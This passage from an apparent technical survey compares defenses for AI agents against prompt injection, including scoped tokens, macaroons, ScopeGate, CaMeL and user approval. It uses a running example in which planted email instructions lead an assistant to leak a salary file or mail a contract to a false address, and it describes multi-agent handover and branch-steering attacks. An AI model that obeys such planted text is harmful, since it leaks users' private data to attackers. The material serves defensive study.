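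The authorization server asks Alice to approve these details and makes them available to the mail service, which must enforce them. The server must reject any type or field that it doesn't recognize, so the assistant's developers can't make up a field such as received_to. Someone has to define the type, design the consent prompt and program the mail service to apply the limits. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) notes that the standard also has no metadata for describing these types, so clients have to learn about them through separate agreements. That draft would let clients look the types up, which would make fine-grained access easier to adopt, but a provider could still offer only coarse scopes.

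A client can also ask for a token that covers only part of an earlier approval. Lodderstedt and colleagues give no general method for deciding whether one request is narrower than another, because the fields mean different things at different services. For example, permission to write may include permission to read at one service but not at another. The authorization server therefore needs a comparison rule for each type.

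### Tokens for one transaction

Transaction tokens carry the details of a single request through a company's internal services. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), an OAuth working group draft, has the service that receives an outside request exchange the incoming access token for a transaction token. The token contains a unique transaction number and a claim called tctx, whose contents stay fixed as the request moves from service to service. In the draft's example, tctx records an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. Transaction tokens should last minutes at most, and the example token lasts six.

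Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, an individual draft, adds information about the agent. A shortened token for Alice's summary might look like this:

```json
{
  "aud": "company-systems",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant" },
  "txn": "summary-1007",
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791363900,
  "tctx": {
    "received_from": "2026-10-07T00:00",
    "received_to": "2026-10-07T09:00"
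  }
}
```

If the mail service applies the limits in tctx, Mallory's message can again reach only the 11 other messages, and only for five minutes. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment decide how a service checks a call against the token.

The timing of the exchange determines whether the token restrains the assistant. In Raut's flow for an outside agent, the user gives the agent a task, the agent calls the company's entry service, and that service requests the transaction token. The model has already chosen the call by then, so if it has chosen to mail out the salary file, the token will record that choice and protect it from tampering on the way to the mail service.

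To limit the assistant, the chat application has to get the token when Alice types her request, before the model reads her mail. The company could enforce this order because the draft lets the token service decide which services may request which details. For example, the token service could allow the chat application to start a transaction but allow the assistant only to narrow an existing one. Raut also forbids the token service from relying on an agent's own reports when filling in agent-specific fields that affect authorization. Applying the same rule to tctx would prevent a misled model from setting its own limits.

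Transaction tokens work only within one trust domain, a group of systems under common security controls, and services may not use them as OAuth access tokens. Alice's assistant therefore couldn't present one to Microsoft Graph. The tokens also don't prevent replay, so a thief can reuse a copied token until it expires unless the services track the transaction numbers they have already seen.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

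Both OAuth extensions require a server to issue every narrower token. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, treats this as a structural limitation of OAuth. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for multi-agent systems, criticizes token exchange for requiring a network request each time one agent delegates to another.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a bearer token to which any holder can add conditions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it. The holder can then pass on a narrower form of its authority that the recipient cannot widen, which is called attenuation.

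A macaroon depends on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a secret key and a message. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key or work backward from the code to the key. Let K be the mail service's secret key and id a public identifier for the token. The service, or anyone who later holds the token, builds this chain:

σ₀ = HMAC(K, id)

σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, "operation = read")

σ₂ = HMAC(σ₁, "received October 7, 00:00 to 09:00")

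The finished macaroon contains id, the two caveats and σ₂. Its holder can add another caveat by using σ₂ as the next key. Removing the date caveat would require σ₁, which the holder can't work out from σ₂. The mail service knows K, so it can recompute the chain, compare the last value with the one in the macaroon and check every caveat against the request.

If R₀ is the set of actions that the original token permits and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies caveat i, then after n caveats the token permits

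Rₙ = R₀ ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ.

Each caveat added to a macaroon either narrows the set of requests it allows or leaves that set unchanged, so macaroons don't need the comparison rules that Rich Authorization Requests do. In an example from Birgisson and colleagues, a forum holds a macaroon for blocks 100 to 500 of a storage service. The forum gives one user a macaroon for block 235 alone, which works only from one network address and expires before the forum's own.

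The chain prevents a holder from widening a grant but doesn't require the holder to narrow it. Alice's chat application should therefore add the caveats before it gives the token to the assistant. If the assistant's host keeps the original macaroon and narrows copies of it, the host may attach the original when Mallory's message contains an instruction to fetch an older email.

Another practical drawback of macaroons is that only the target service can verify them, because verification requires the service's secret key. Madden (2024) lists standard OAuth fields, such as scope, audience and expiry, that can serve as caveats, but gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

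Biscuit, a newer token format, uses public-key signatures, so other services can verify a token without sharing a secret. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) criticizes macaroons for making developers invent their own caveat format. Biscuit has a common rule language based on the logic language Datalog. A holder can still add restrictions offline, and according to the Biscuit library's documentation, removing or changing one makes the signature check fail. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts the project, lists a tooling release in August 2025 and a progress review in July 2026. Alice's mail provider would still have to accept Biscuit tokens.

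*AgentCap* (2026) adds a limit on the number of calls. Each token covers one action on one resource and has a call budget b. A token derived from it covers the same action and resource, with a budget b′ ≤ b and an expiry no later than the original's. This can help even when the scope is coarse, since an assistant with a budget of 12 reads can't go through 20,000 messages. It can still use some of those reads on the wrong messages. Because the rule b′ ≤ b applies to each derived token separately, two tokens derived from the same 12-read token could together allow 24 reads unless the gateway also counts them against the original. Surapani and colleagues name limits on the combined effect of permitted calls as one of the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

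The table shows what Mallory's message could reach under each grant for the morning summary, assuming the mail service enforces the limits and the assistant has no other token.

| Grant | Other messages | Files | Mail sent as Alice | Who can narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's original three scopes | 19,999 | 50,000 | To anyone | Authorization server |
| Mail reading only, for five minutes | 19,999 | None | None | Authorization server |
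| Rich Authorization Request for this morning's mail | 11 | None | None | Authorization server |
| Transaction token with the same window | 11 | None | None | Transaction token service |
| Macaroon or Biscuit with the same window | 11 | None | None | Any holder |

### Who writes the grant

None of these formats specifies how to turn "summarize today's mail" into a time window. It is easiest to have the assistant's model write the request, but if the model has already read the mail, Mallory's instructions in it can make the model request the salary file too. The software should therefore set the grant before the model reads any mail, using only what Alice typed. *CAPMAS* uses encoders, models that convert text into numerical representations, to infer permissions from a user's query. Mallory's instructions can't affect an encoder that never sees the mail, but the encoder can still infer the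 wrong permissions from Alice's words, such as access to her whole mailbox when she types "catch me up".

Alice's request doesn't always identify a specific file. If she asks the assistant to send a supplier whichever contract the supplier's message mentions, nobody can name the file until the assistant has read the message. Lodderstedt and colleagues solve a similar problem, in which a client needs a medical record but doesn't know its number. The client requests access to one record, and the user chooses which one while giving consent. Alice could choose the contract from a list in the same way. Mallory might cause the assistant to ask for a file, but Alice's choice would both identify the file and authorize its use, as a capability does in Hardy's solution.

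A third-party caveat in a macaroon can defer a decision by making the token usable only with proof from another service. For example, the assistant could hold a token for sending mail that works only with fresh proof that Alice has approved the message. PAuth, another 2026 proposal that Dantuluri and Sundi summarize, is meant to avoid asking her. It derives from the user's request where each value in a call should come from, so the receiving service can distinguish a legitimate value from an injected one.

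Asking the user for approval becomes more of a burden as the number of tasks grows. If Alice gives the assistant 30 tasks a day and each needs two approvals, she sees 60 prompts. She will probably start approving them without reading, a problem known as consent fatigue, and Mallory needs only one careless approval. More detailed prompts could make this worse because they take longer to read. RFC 9396 leaves the design of the prompt to each deployment and contains no data on how users respond.

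As a compromise, the standard allows Alice to approve mail reading once and the assistant's software to then request a narrower token for each task. The authorization server compares each request with her earlier approval and needs to prompt her only if the request goes beyond it. This would reserve prompts for unusual requests, such as sending a file outside the company. But her broad approval stays in force, so the software could also get a broad token without a prompt. The protection therefore depends on the code that requests the tokens, which has to be outside the model's control.

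### A broker for chains of agents

Dantuluri and Sundi combine several of these techniques in an authorization broker. A token that covers Alice's task is derived from her sign-in. When one agent gives part of the task to another, the broker exchanges the first agent's token for a new one that covers only that part, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. Agents prove who they are with workload identities, which are credentials for running programs. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token without consulting a model and logs the chain of delegation. If an administrator revokes a token, the broker also rejects any tokens derived from it.

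Suppose the assistant asks a search agent to find a supplier's contract. The search agent's token lets it read the contracts folder and nothing else. An instruction planted in one of those contracts can't make the search agent send mail, even if the assistant is allowed to. The token is also bound to the search agent, so it won't work from a different program if someone steals it. This binding doesn't stop planted instructions, because a search agent that follows one makes the calls under its own identity.

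The researchers attacked their own design in 11 ways, and the broker blocked them all:

| Goal | What they tried | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Forge or alter a token | Forging from scratch or with a guessed secret, and removing, widening or corrupting a caveat | 5 |
| Use another agent's token | Replaying it, binding it to a different agent or delegating it onward | 3 |
| Gain authority through an exchange | Requesting a wider scope | 1 |
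| Use authority after it has ended | Presenting an expired token or one derived from a revoked token | 2 |

In another test, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity was able to use the victim's stolen token. The design allows this, so the binding is only as strong as the system that verifies workload identities. The broker also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens. That test could have revealed a programming error, but a correct program would be expected to reject them all because a valid HMAC is so hard to guess.

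The reduction from 8,100 reachable actions to an average of 1.5 follows from how the researchers built their simulation. They gave the bearer token permission for all 8,100 actions, while the broker allows exactly the actions in the delegated sub-task, so 1.5 is the average number of actions in the sub-tasks they generated.

Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the size of the reduction depends on how large the task is relative to its environment. They put more weight on the finding that an agent's reach doesn't grow as a company adds tools and data. That also follows from the rule, so the simulation mainly confirms that their roughly 160-line program enforces the rule correctly. It doesn't show that real office work can fit into such small grants.

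The researchers evaluated the broker without a live language model and haven't yet connected it to the agent frameworks they studied. They report that a check took 2.6 microseconds and an exchange took 5.4 on a laptop. These times are too short to include the network request that *CAPMAS* identifies as overhead in token exchange.

One study compared four frameworks against its own eight requirements. It tested LangGraph by running it with a scripted agent in place of a model, and assessed CrewAI and AutoGen from their code and MCP from its specification. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements, and MCP met some, most of them only partly. Mellafe Zuvic independently reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph, which makes that result more convincing.

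A second comparison, of nine standards and token formats, is based entirely on the researchers' reading of the specifications. They found that none meets all eight requirements, and they invite others to check their judgments. Those judgments are worth checking because the two comparisons differ on whether MCP meets the requirements for key rotation, revocation and audit logs.

The researchers' employer, VotalAI, says its product, LLM Shield, meets the same eight requirements by other means. The published results come from a separate, unreleased test program, so they don't show how well the product works. The conflict of interest matters most for the choice of requirements, since a different list could make existing standards look better or the broker look worse.

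### When the task itself is to send mail

Even a grant that matches the task exactly can allow a leak. Suppose Alice asks the assistant to answer today's 12 messages. It needs permission to read them and to reply to their senders, one of whom is Mallory. In her message, Mallory can tell the assistant to include the contents of the other 11 in its reply to her. If the assistant complies, it leaks those messages using only the permissions the task requires.

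Splitting the task would prevent that leak. The host could run the assistant 12 times, each time with a fresh context and a token that only lets it read one message and reply to its sender. The run that reads Mallory's message would have nobody else's mail to give her. This works only if the runs don't share memory or tokens. The replies might be worse, since the assistant couldn't use a supplier's message to answer a colleague's question about it.

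A grant can also fix the recipient and attachment of an outgoing message. If Alice asks the assistant to send a particular contract to a particular supplier, the token can specify both, so Mallory can interfere only with the wording of the message. The token can't specify the recipient in advance when choosing one is part of the task. If Alice says "send this to whoever in legal should see it", the token can restrict the assistant to addresses in the legal department. That prevents the assistant from sending the contract to Mallory, but her message could still lead it to choose the wrong lawyer.

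## Checking each call outside the model

An authorization server issues a token before the assistant has chosen what to do with it, so the token can't specify every detail of a call. When the model proposes a call, the host can check the tool, recipient and attachment against a policy and refuse the call before anything leaves the company.

### Which tools the agent sees and which calls it may make

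Developers usually control an agent by choosing which tools to give its model. Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating, although it has little to do with Hardy's capabilities. If the assistant has no tool for sending mail, Mallory's message can't make it call one. But once a developer adds the tool, the model fills in the recipient and attachment for every message. Per-call authorization is the separate decision whether a proposed call, with those values, may go ahead.

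A tool's schema specifies only the type of each argument, so checking a call against it would reject a payment amount that isn't a number but accept any well-formed account number, including Mallory's. If the host checks only the tool's name and the schema, the model in effect both chooses the action and authorizes it. The security principle of complete mediation requires software to check every use of authority when it happens, not only at setup. Alice's mail and file services do check every call, but only against her rights and the assistant's permissions.

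Mellafe Zuvic audited three toolkits for building agents to see whether they add a stricter check, reading the public source code of fixed versions and tracing each proposed call from the model's output to the tool. A toolkit passed if, by default, it compared the argument values with a policy and refused any call that failed.

| Toolkit | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
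|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists, and its arguments usually have the right form | Any veto based on values, since the built-in callbacks only observe calls |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists, and a schema describes its arguments | Any approval step, which the tool's developer has to write |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit, for payments | The action is on a fixed list, and the API key permits it | Limits on the amount, the customer and the redirect address |

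None of the three passed. Mellafe Zuvic also ran a fixed, malicious proposal through LangChain to change the account that receives a merchant's payouts, and LangChain made the change in a mock payment system. Because the proposal was fixed, the test shows how the software handles a bad call but doesn't measure how often a model proposes one. The 27-model sweep described earlier suggests that some models do so often.

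The audit covers only default settings in public code. Stripe's remote MCP service may add its own checks, and developers can add checks to any of the toolkits. Mellafe Zuvic therefore doesn't call the gap a vulnerability in these products. It becomes one when a developer relies on the defaults in an application that exposes a tool for moving money.

### ScopeGate, stage by stage

Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate to fill the gap. It sits between the model and the tools and allows or denies each proposed call without using a language model. Suppose a merchant's policy permits payouts to one account, `acct_MERCHANT_001`, but a planted message leads the merchant's agent to propose paying `acct_ATTACKER_999` instead. The table shows what happens to that call and to a refund to a permitted customer for an amount of "NaN", a special value meaning "not a number".

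| Stage | What ScopeGate checks | Altered payout account | Refund of "NaN" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy lists this tool | Passes | Passes |
| Authorization | Each restricted argument has a permitted value | Denied | Passes |
| Money ceiling | The amount is a finite number from zero to the limit | Not reached | Denied |
| Idempotency | The call has a trusted key identifying the operation, which limits repeats | Not reached | Not reached |

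The last stage denies calls by default. ScopeGate allows a call only if it has passed every applicable check, and it treats an error during a check as a refusal.

An early version of the rule let the NaN refund through because it denied amounts greater than the ceiling, and computers treat "NaN is greater than 100" as false. Mellafe Zuvic found the mistake during testing and changed the rule to require a finite number within the range.

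In the final tests, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks, including some that used account names with invisible characters or look-alike letters. In another test, the language model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and saw the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorized attempts. The other rounds produced nine malformed calls and two harmless ones. In a separate test of 10 harmless calls, ScopeGate refused none.

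These samples are small, and they support different conclusions. ScopeGate is a fixed program that always gives the same answer to the same call and policy, so the 48 attacks work like a checklist for finding bugs. They found one, but they can't rule out bugs that other kinds of attack would expose.

If the 29 attempts were a random sample of what attackers would try, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10 percent, since (1 − 0.098)^29 is roughly 0.05. But all 29 came from one model that was adapting to refusals, so the real uncertainty is larger.

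The evidence about harmless calls is even weaker. A gate that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow 10 legitimate calls in a row about 6 percent of the time. An office assistant also makes more varied calls than a payment agent, so its policy would be harder to get right.

### Keeping the policy out of the model's reach

ScopeGate stops the altered payout because the planted message can change the proposed account but not the list of permitted accounts. If the model wrote or extended the list, the same message could corrupt both. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires the operator to build the policy from data that no model output has influenced, and to keep it fixed throughout a conversation.

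The rule also has to cover indirect influence. Suppose the host lets the assistant add contacts and send mail to anyone in Alice's contacts. Mallory's message could make the assistant add her address and then send her the salary file, and both calls would pass.

The check must also cover every route to the outside. A developer can put ScopeGate inside the application, in a separate program beside it or in a central gateway, though Mellafe Zuvic tested it only inside the application. An assistant that can also run its own code or open web addresses may be able to bypass ScopeGate wherever it is placed. ScopeGate also doesn't check the text that an assistant shows its user, and in EchoLeak data leaked through that text.

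### What a list of permitted values misses

An allowlist suits a payout account because the merchant knows the right answer in advance. Outgoing mail is harder. Suppose the policy lets the assistant send any of 300 contracts to any of 40 suppliers. ScopeGate checks each argument against its own list, so together the lists permit

300 × 40 = 12,000

combinations. If each contract belongs to one supplier, only 300 of these are right. One supplier could plant an instruction to send it a competitor's contract, and the recipient and the file would both pass.

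The company could add a rule that pairs each contract with its supplier, but the rule still wouldn't show whether Alice wanted to send the contract today. Siu and colleagues argue that a complete check has to establish four things:

- The agent is still pursuing the user's task.
- This action serves that task.
- Any outside instruction behind the action either came from an authenticated source or serves the task.
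- The data may go to this destination.

An allowlist of recipients covers only part of the last requirement. It can also miss harm that builds up over several calls, each of which might be acceptable alone. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an agent copies a sensitive file into a code repository and later opens the repository to every account on the system.

### CaMeL: following where data came from

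Software can catch some of these cases if it records where each value in a call came from. The leading example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it builds on his own proposal to split an agent between two models. The planning model sees Alice's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The quarantined model reads her mail but has no tools. It can return a value, such as a summary or an address, which the program uses without showing it to the planning model.

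For the morning summary, the program might be:

```python
messages = list_mail("2026-10-07")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize these messages", messages)
show(summary)
```

The planning model writes these lines without seeing the messages. Mallory's instructions reach only the quarantined model, so they can't add a file search or an outgoing message to the program. They can still distort the summary or add to it an image address like EchoLeak's, so the application has to control what it displays as well as what it sends.

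Separating the models isn't enough when the task depends on a value from untrusted text. Suppose Alice asks the assistant to send a contract to a supplier at the address given in today's mail, and Mallory has sent an email saying the supplier's address has changed. The program correctly calls the mail tool, but the quarantined model may fill in Mallory's address.

CaMeL deals with this by attaching labels to values. It calls these labels capabilities, although they don't grant access as Hardy's capabilities do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the labels record a value's sources and who may read it. A special interpreter runs the program and copies the labels to anything computed from a labeled value, so the address keeps the label of the message it came from.

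Before each call, the interpreter runs a policy function that checks the tool, the arguments and their labels. A policy for outgoing mail could allow an address that Alice typed but block one taken from a message, or require her to confirm it. It could also block a contract from being sent to anyone who isn't on that contract's list of permitted readers, which would stop a supplier from getting a competitor's contract.

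This resembles the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues studied. Such tracking would be too strict for an assistant with a single model, but CaMeL's planning model doesn't receive Mallory's message, so the interpreter can treat the program as trusted and only particular values as untrusted.

### What CaMeL costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office, banking and travel tasks and plants attacks in the data they read. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in the original tests while keeping "comparable task performance". Other researchers later reran the tests and confirmed the security, but found a much larger loss of useful work.

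Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival system of the same name, covers all 97 AgentDojo tasks.

| Test of CaMeL | Policies | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
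| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| All of AgentDojo, in the rival's test | Not specified | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |

CaMeL still keeps untrusted text away from the planning model when its policies are off, so those rows don't describe an undefended agent. Siu and colleagues cite an earlier AgentDojo result in which agents without a defense completed 69.0 percent of harmless tasks. Adding a classifier that looked for planted instructions cut successful attacks by 86 percent, but it also lowered task completion to 41.5 percent. CaMeL therefore isn't unusual in reducing the number of tasks agents complete, though the tests used different models and their results aren't directly comparable.

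The rival system completed 59 of the 97 harmless tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. Its developers adapted CaMeL for their own test, so the comparison deserves some caution. Garby and colleagues also had a competing design to promote. Their intervals are wide because they used only 16 distinct tasks, but completed work fell by almost half for both models.

Some of the loss is hard to avoid. A policy that blocks payment details taken from a file also blocks payment of a legitimate bill in that file. The planning model must also write its program without seeing the data, so it can't determine which steps to include if Alice asks the assistant to deal with whatever today's messages need.

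The perfect security scores also need careful interpretation. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needs a call or file that the user's task would never involve. Separating the two models is usually enough to defeat these attacks. The other 47 combinations test the labels and policies more directly. With MiMo-v2.5 and policies on, CaMeL resisted the attack in all 141 runs of these combinations, but the runs were repetitions of the same 47. Garby and colleagues calculate that its true resistance rate could be as low as 92.4 percent.

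### Faults and later designs

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a variable public when its value reveals private data. In a simplified version of their example, a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" if a private bank balance is low. CaMeL labels only the variables that change in the branch it runs. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the variable stays public even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low.

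The code that retries a failed program runs outside the interpreter and is another source of leaks. Each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact through whether a policy blocked it. Twenty attempts could in principle distinguish 2²⁰ (about a million) values, enough to reveal most salaries to the dollar.

Mallory would struggle to exploit either leak, because the planning model would have to write a program with the right flaw, and her message never reaches that model. But the model can write a dangerous program by accident. When one task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, CaMeL's planning model wrote a loop that could run any tool the file named, and an attack succeeded when the policies were off.

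Randori, Garby and colleagues' alternative, lets an agent test its program on invented data until it works, then run it on the real data. The planning model can also mark particular uses of untrusted data as acceptable before seeing any. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 harmless banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies, and Garby and colleagues haven't yet tested it on the rest of AgentDojo.

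Both successes involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to pay whatever a file specifies and the attacker replaces the file. The same attack succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, where Debenedetti and colleagues treated it as out of scope. The labels correctly show that the payment details came from the file, but not whether the bill is genuine, so a policy can only accept the file's contents or block the whole task.

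*CaMeLoT* adds a check before the program runs. It converts the program into a map of possible steps and tests every path through the map against rules about the order of steps. For example, a company could require Alice's approval before any message that sends a file outside the company. If a path lacks that approval step, *CaMeLoT* returns the path to the planning model, which can repair the program before any tool runs. This avoids wasted work but can also block safe programs, because the map includes some paths that could never occur.

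The approach is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports keeping up to 57 percent of performance with larger models. It also describes branch steering, in which false information on the screen makes the agent take a branch that its program already contains. For example, if Alice's program forwards urgent messages to her manager, Mallory only has to make her message look urgent to get it forwarded.

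Splitting work among agents can also undo the separation between instructions and data. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, each with its own copy of CaMeL. They asked the coordinator to send Julie a summary of job applicants over Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to also send the data to an outside email address.

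The first two agents handled that instruction as data. The coordinator then put the summary in its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added the outside email. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent this by sending instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels.

In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0 percent with the new channels. They configured no policies in these tests. Their demonstration shows that an attacker who targets the handover can succeed despite the 0.2 percent average. The new channels reduce the number of completed tasks, though less so for more capable models.

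### Asking the user to approve a call

When a policy can't decide, the host can ask Alice. Willison describes a version of CaMeL that sends mail to known addresses and asks only about unfamiliar ones. This can allow tasks that a strict policy would refuse, but it works only if Alice notices when something is wrong.

What the prompt shows her matters a great deal. "Allow the assistant to send mail?" gives her no reason to refuse, since she often wants it to. A useful prompt for Mallory's attack would show four facts:

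- The assistant wants to send the file salaries-2026.
- The recipient is an outside reviewer to whom Alice has never written.
- The recipient's address came from Mallory's message.
- Alice asked only for a summary of today's mail.

The host should take these facts from the proposed call and its own records. If the model writes the prompt after reading Mallory's message, it might describe the salary file as "review notes". An ordinary host can supply every fact except the origin of the address, which requires labels like CaMeL's. Alice's approval should cover only this call and this version of the file. Siu and colleagues warn that someone can replace a file between a check and the agent's use of it.

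None of the evaluations described here measured how often people catch a bad request, so they don't support any particular estimate of how much approval helps. The evidence is indirect. Debenedetti and colleagues list user fatigue among CaMeL's limitations, and Willison notes that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Hunt's case shows that even experts can be fooled, but it isn't enough to estimate how often Alice would make the same mistake.

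Consent fatigue is a reason to ask about fewer calls. Suppose Mallory causes three bad calls in a year of 250 working days. If the host asks Alice to approve 60 calls a day, those three are among 15,000 prompts. If it asks only when a file is going to an address taken from untrusted text, perhaps twice a day, they are among 500. Alice would probably examine each of 500 prompts more carefully than each of 15,000, though that too needs testing.

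The table compares how the controls perform against two attacks by Mallory. In the first, she sends a message requesting the salary file, while Alice wants only a summary. In the second, Alice wants to send a contract to the address in today's mail, and Mallory supplies a false address.

| Control | Salary file during a summary | False address for a contract | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
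| Removing the tool for sending mail | Blocks the message | Blocks the message and Alice's task | Data leaves through displayed text or another tool |
| Checking the tool's schema | Allows the message | Allows the message | Any well-formed value passes |
| ScopeGate with a list of recipients | Blocks the message if the reviewer isn't listed | Blocks the message if Mallory's address isn't listed | A permitted recipient gets the wrong file |
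| CaMeL with policies off | The program contains no such call | Allows the message | Mallory changes a value or distorts the summary |
| CaMeL with a policy on recipients | The program contains no such call | Refuses the message or asks Alice | Mallory distorts the summary, or the policy blocks honest work |
| Alice's approval of each message | Blocks the message if she notices | Blocks the message if she recognizes the address as false | She approves without reading |
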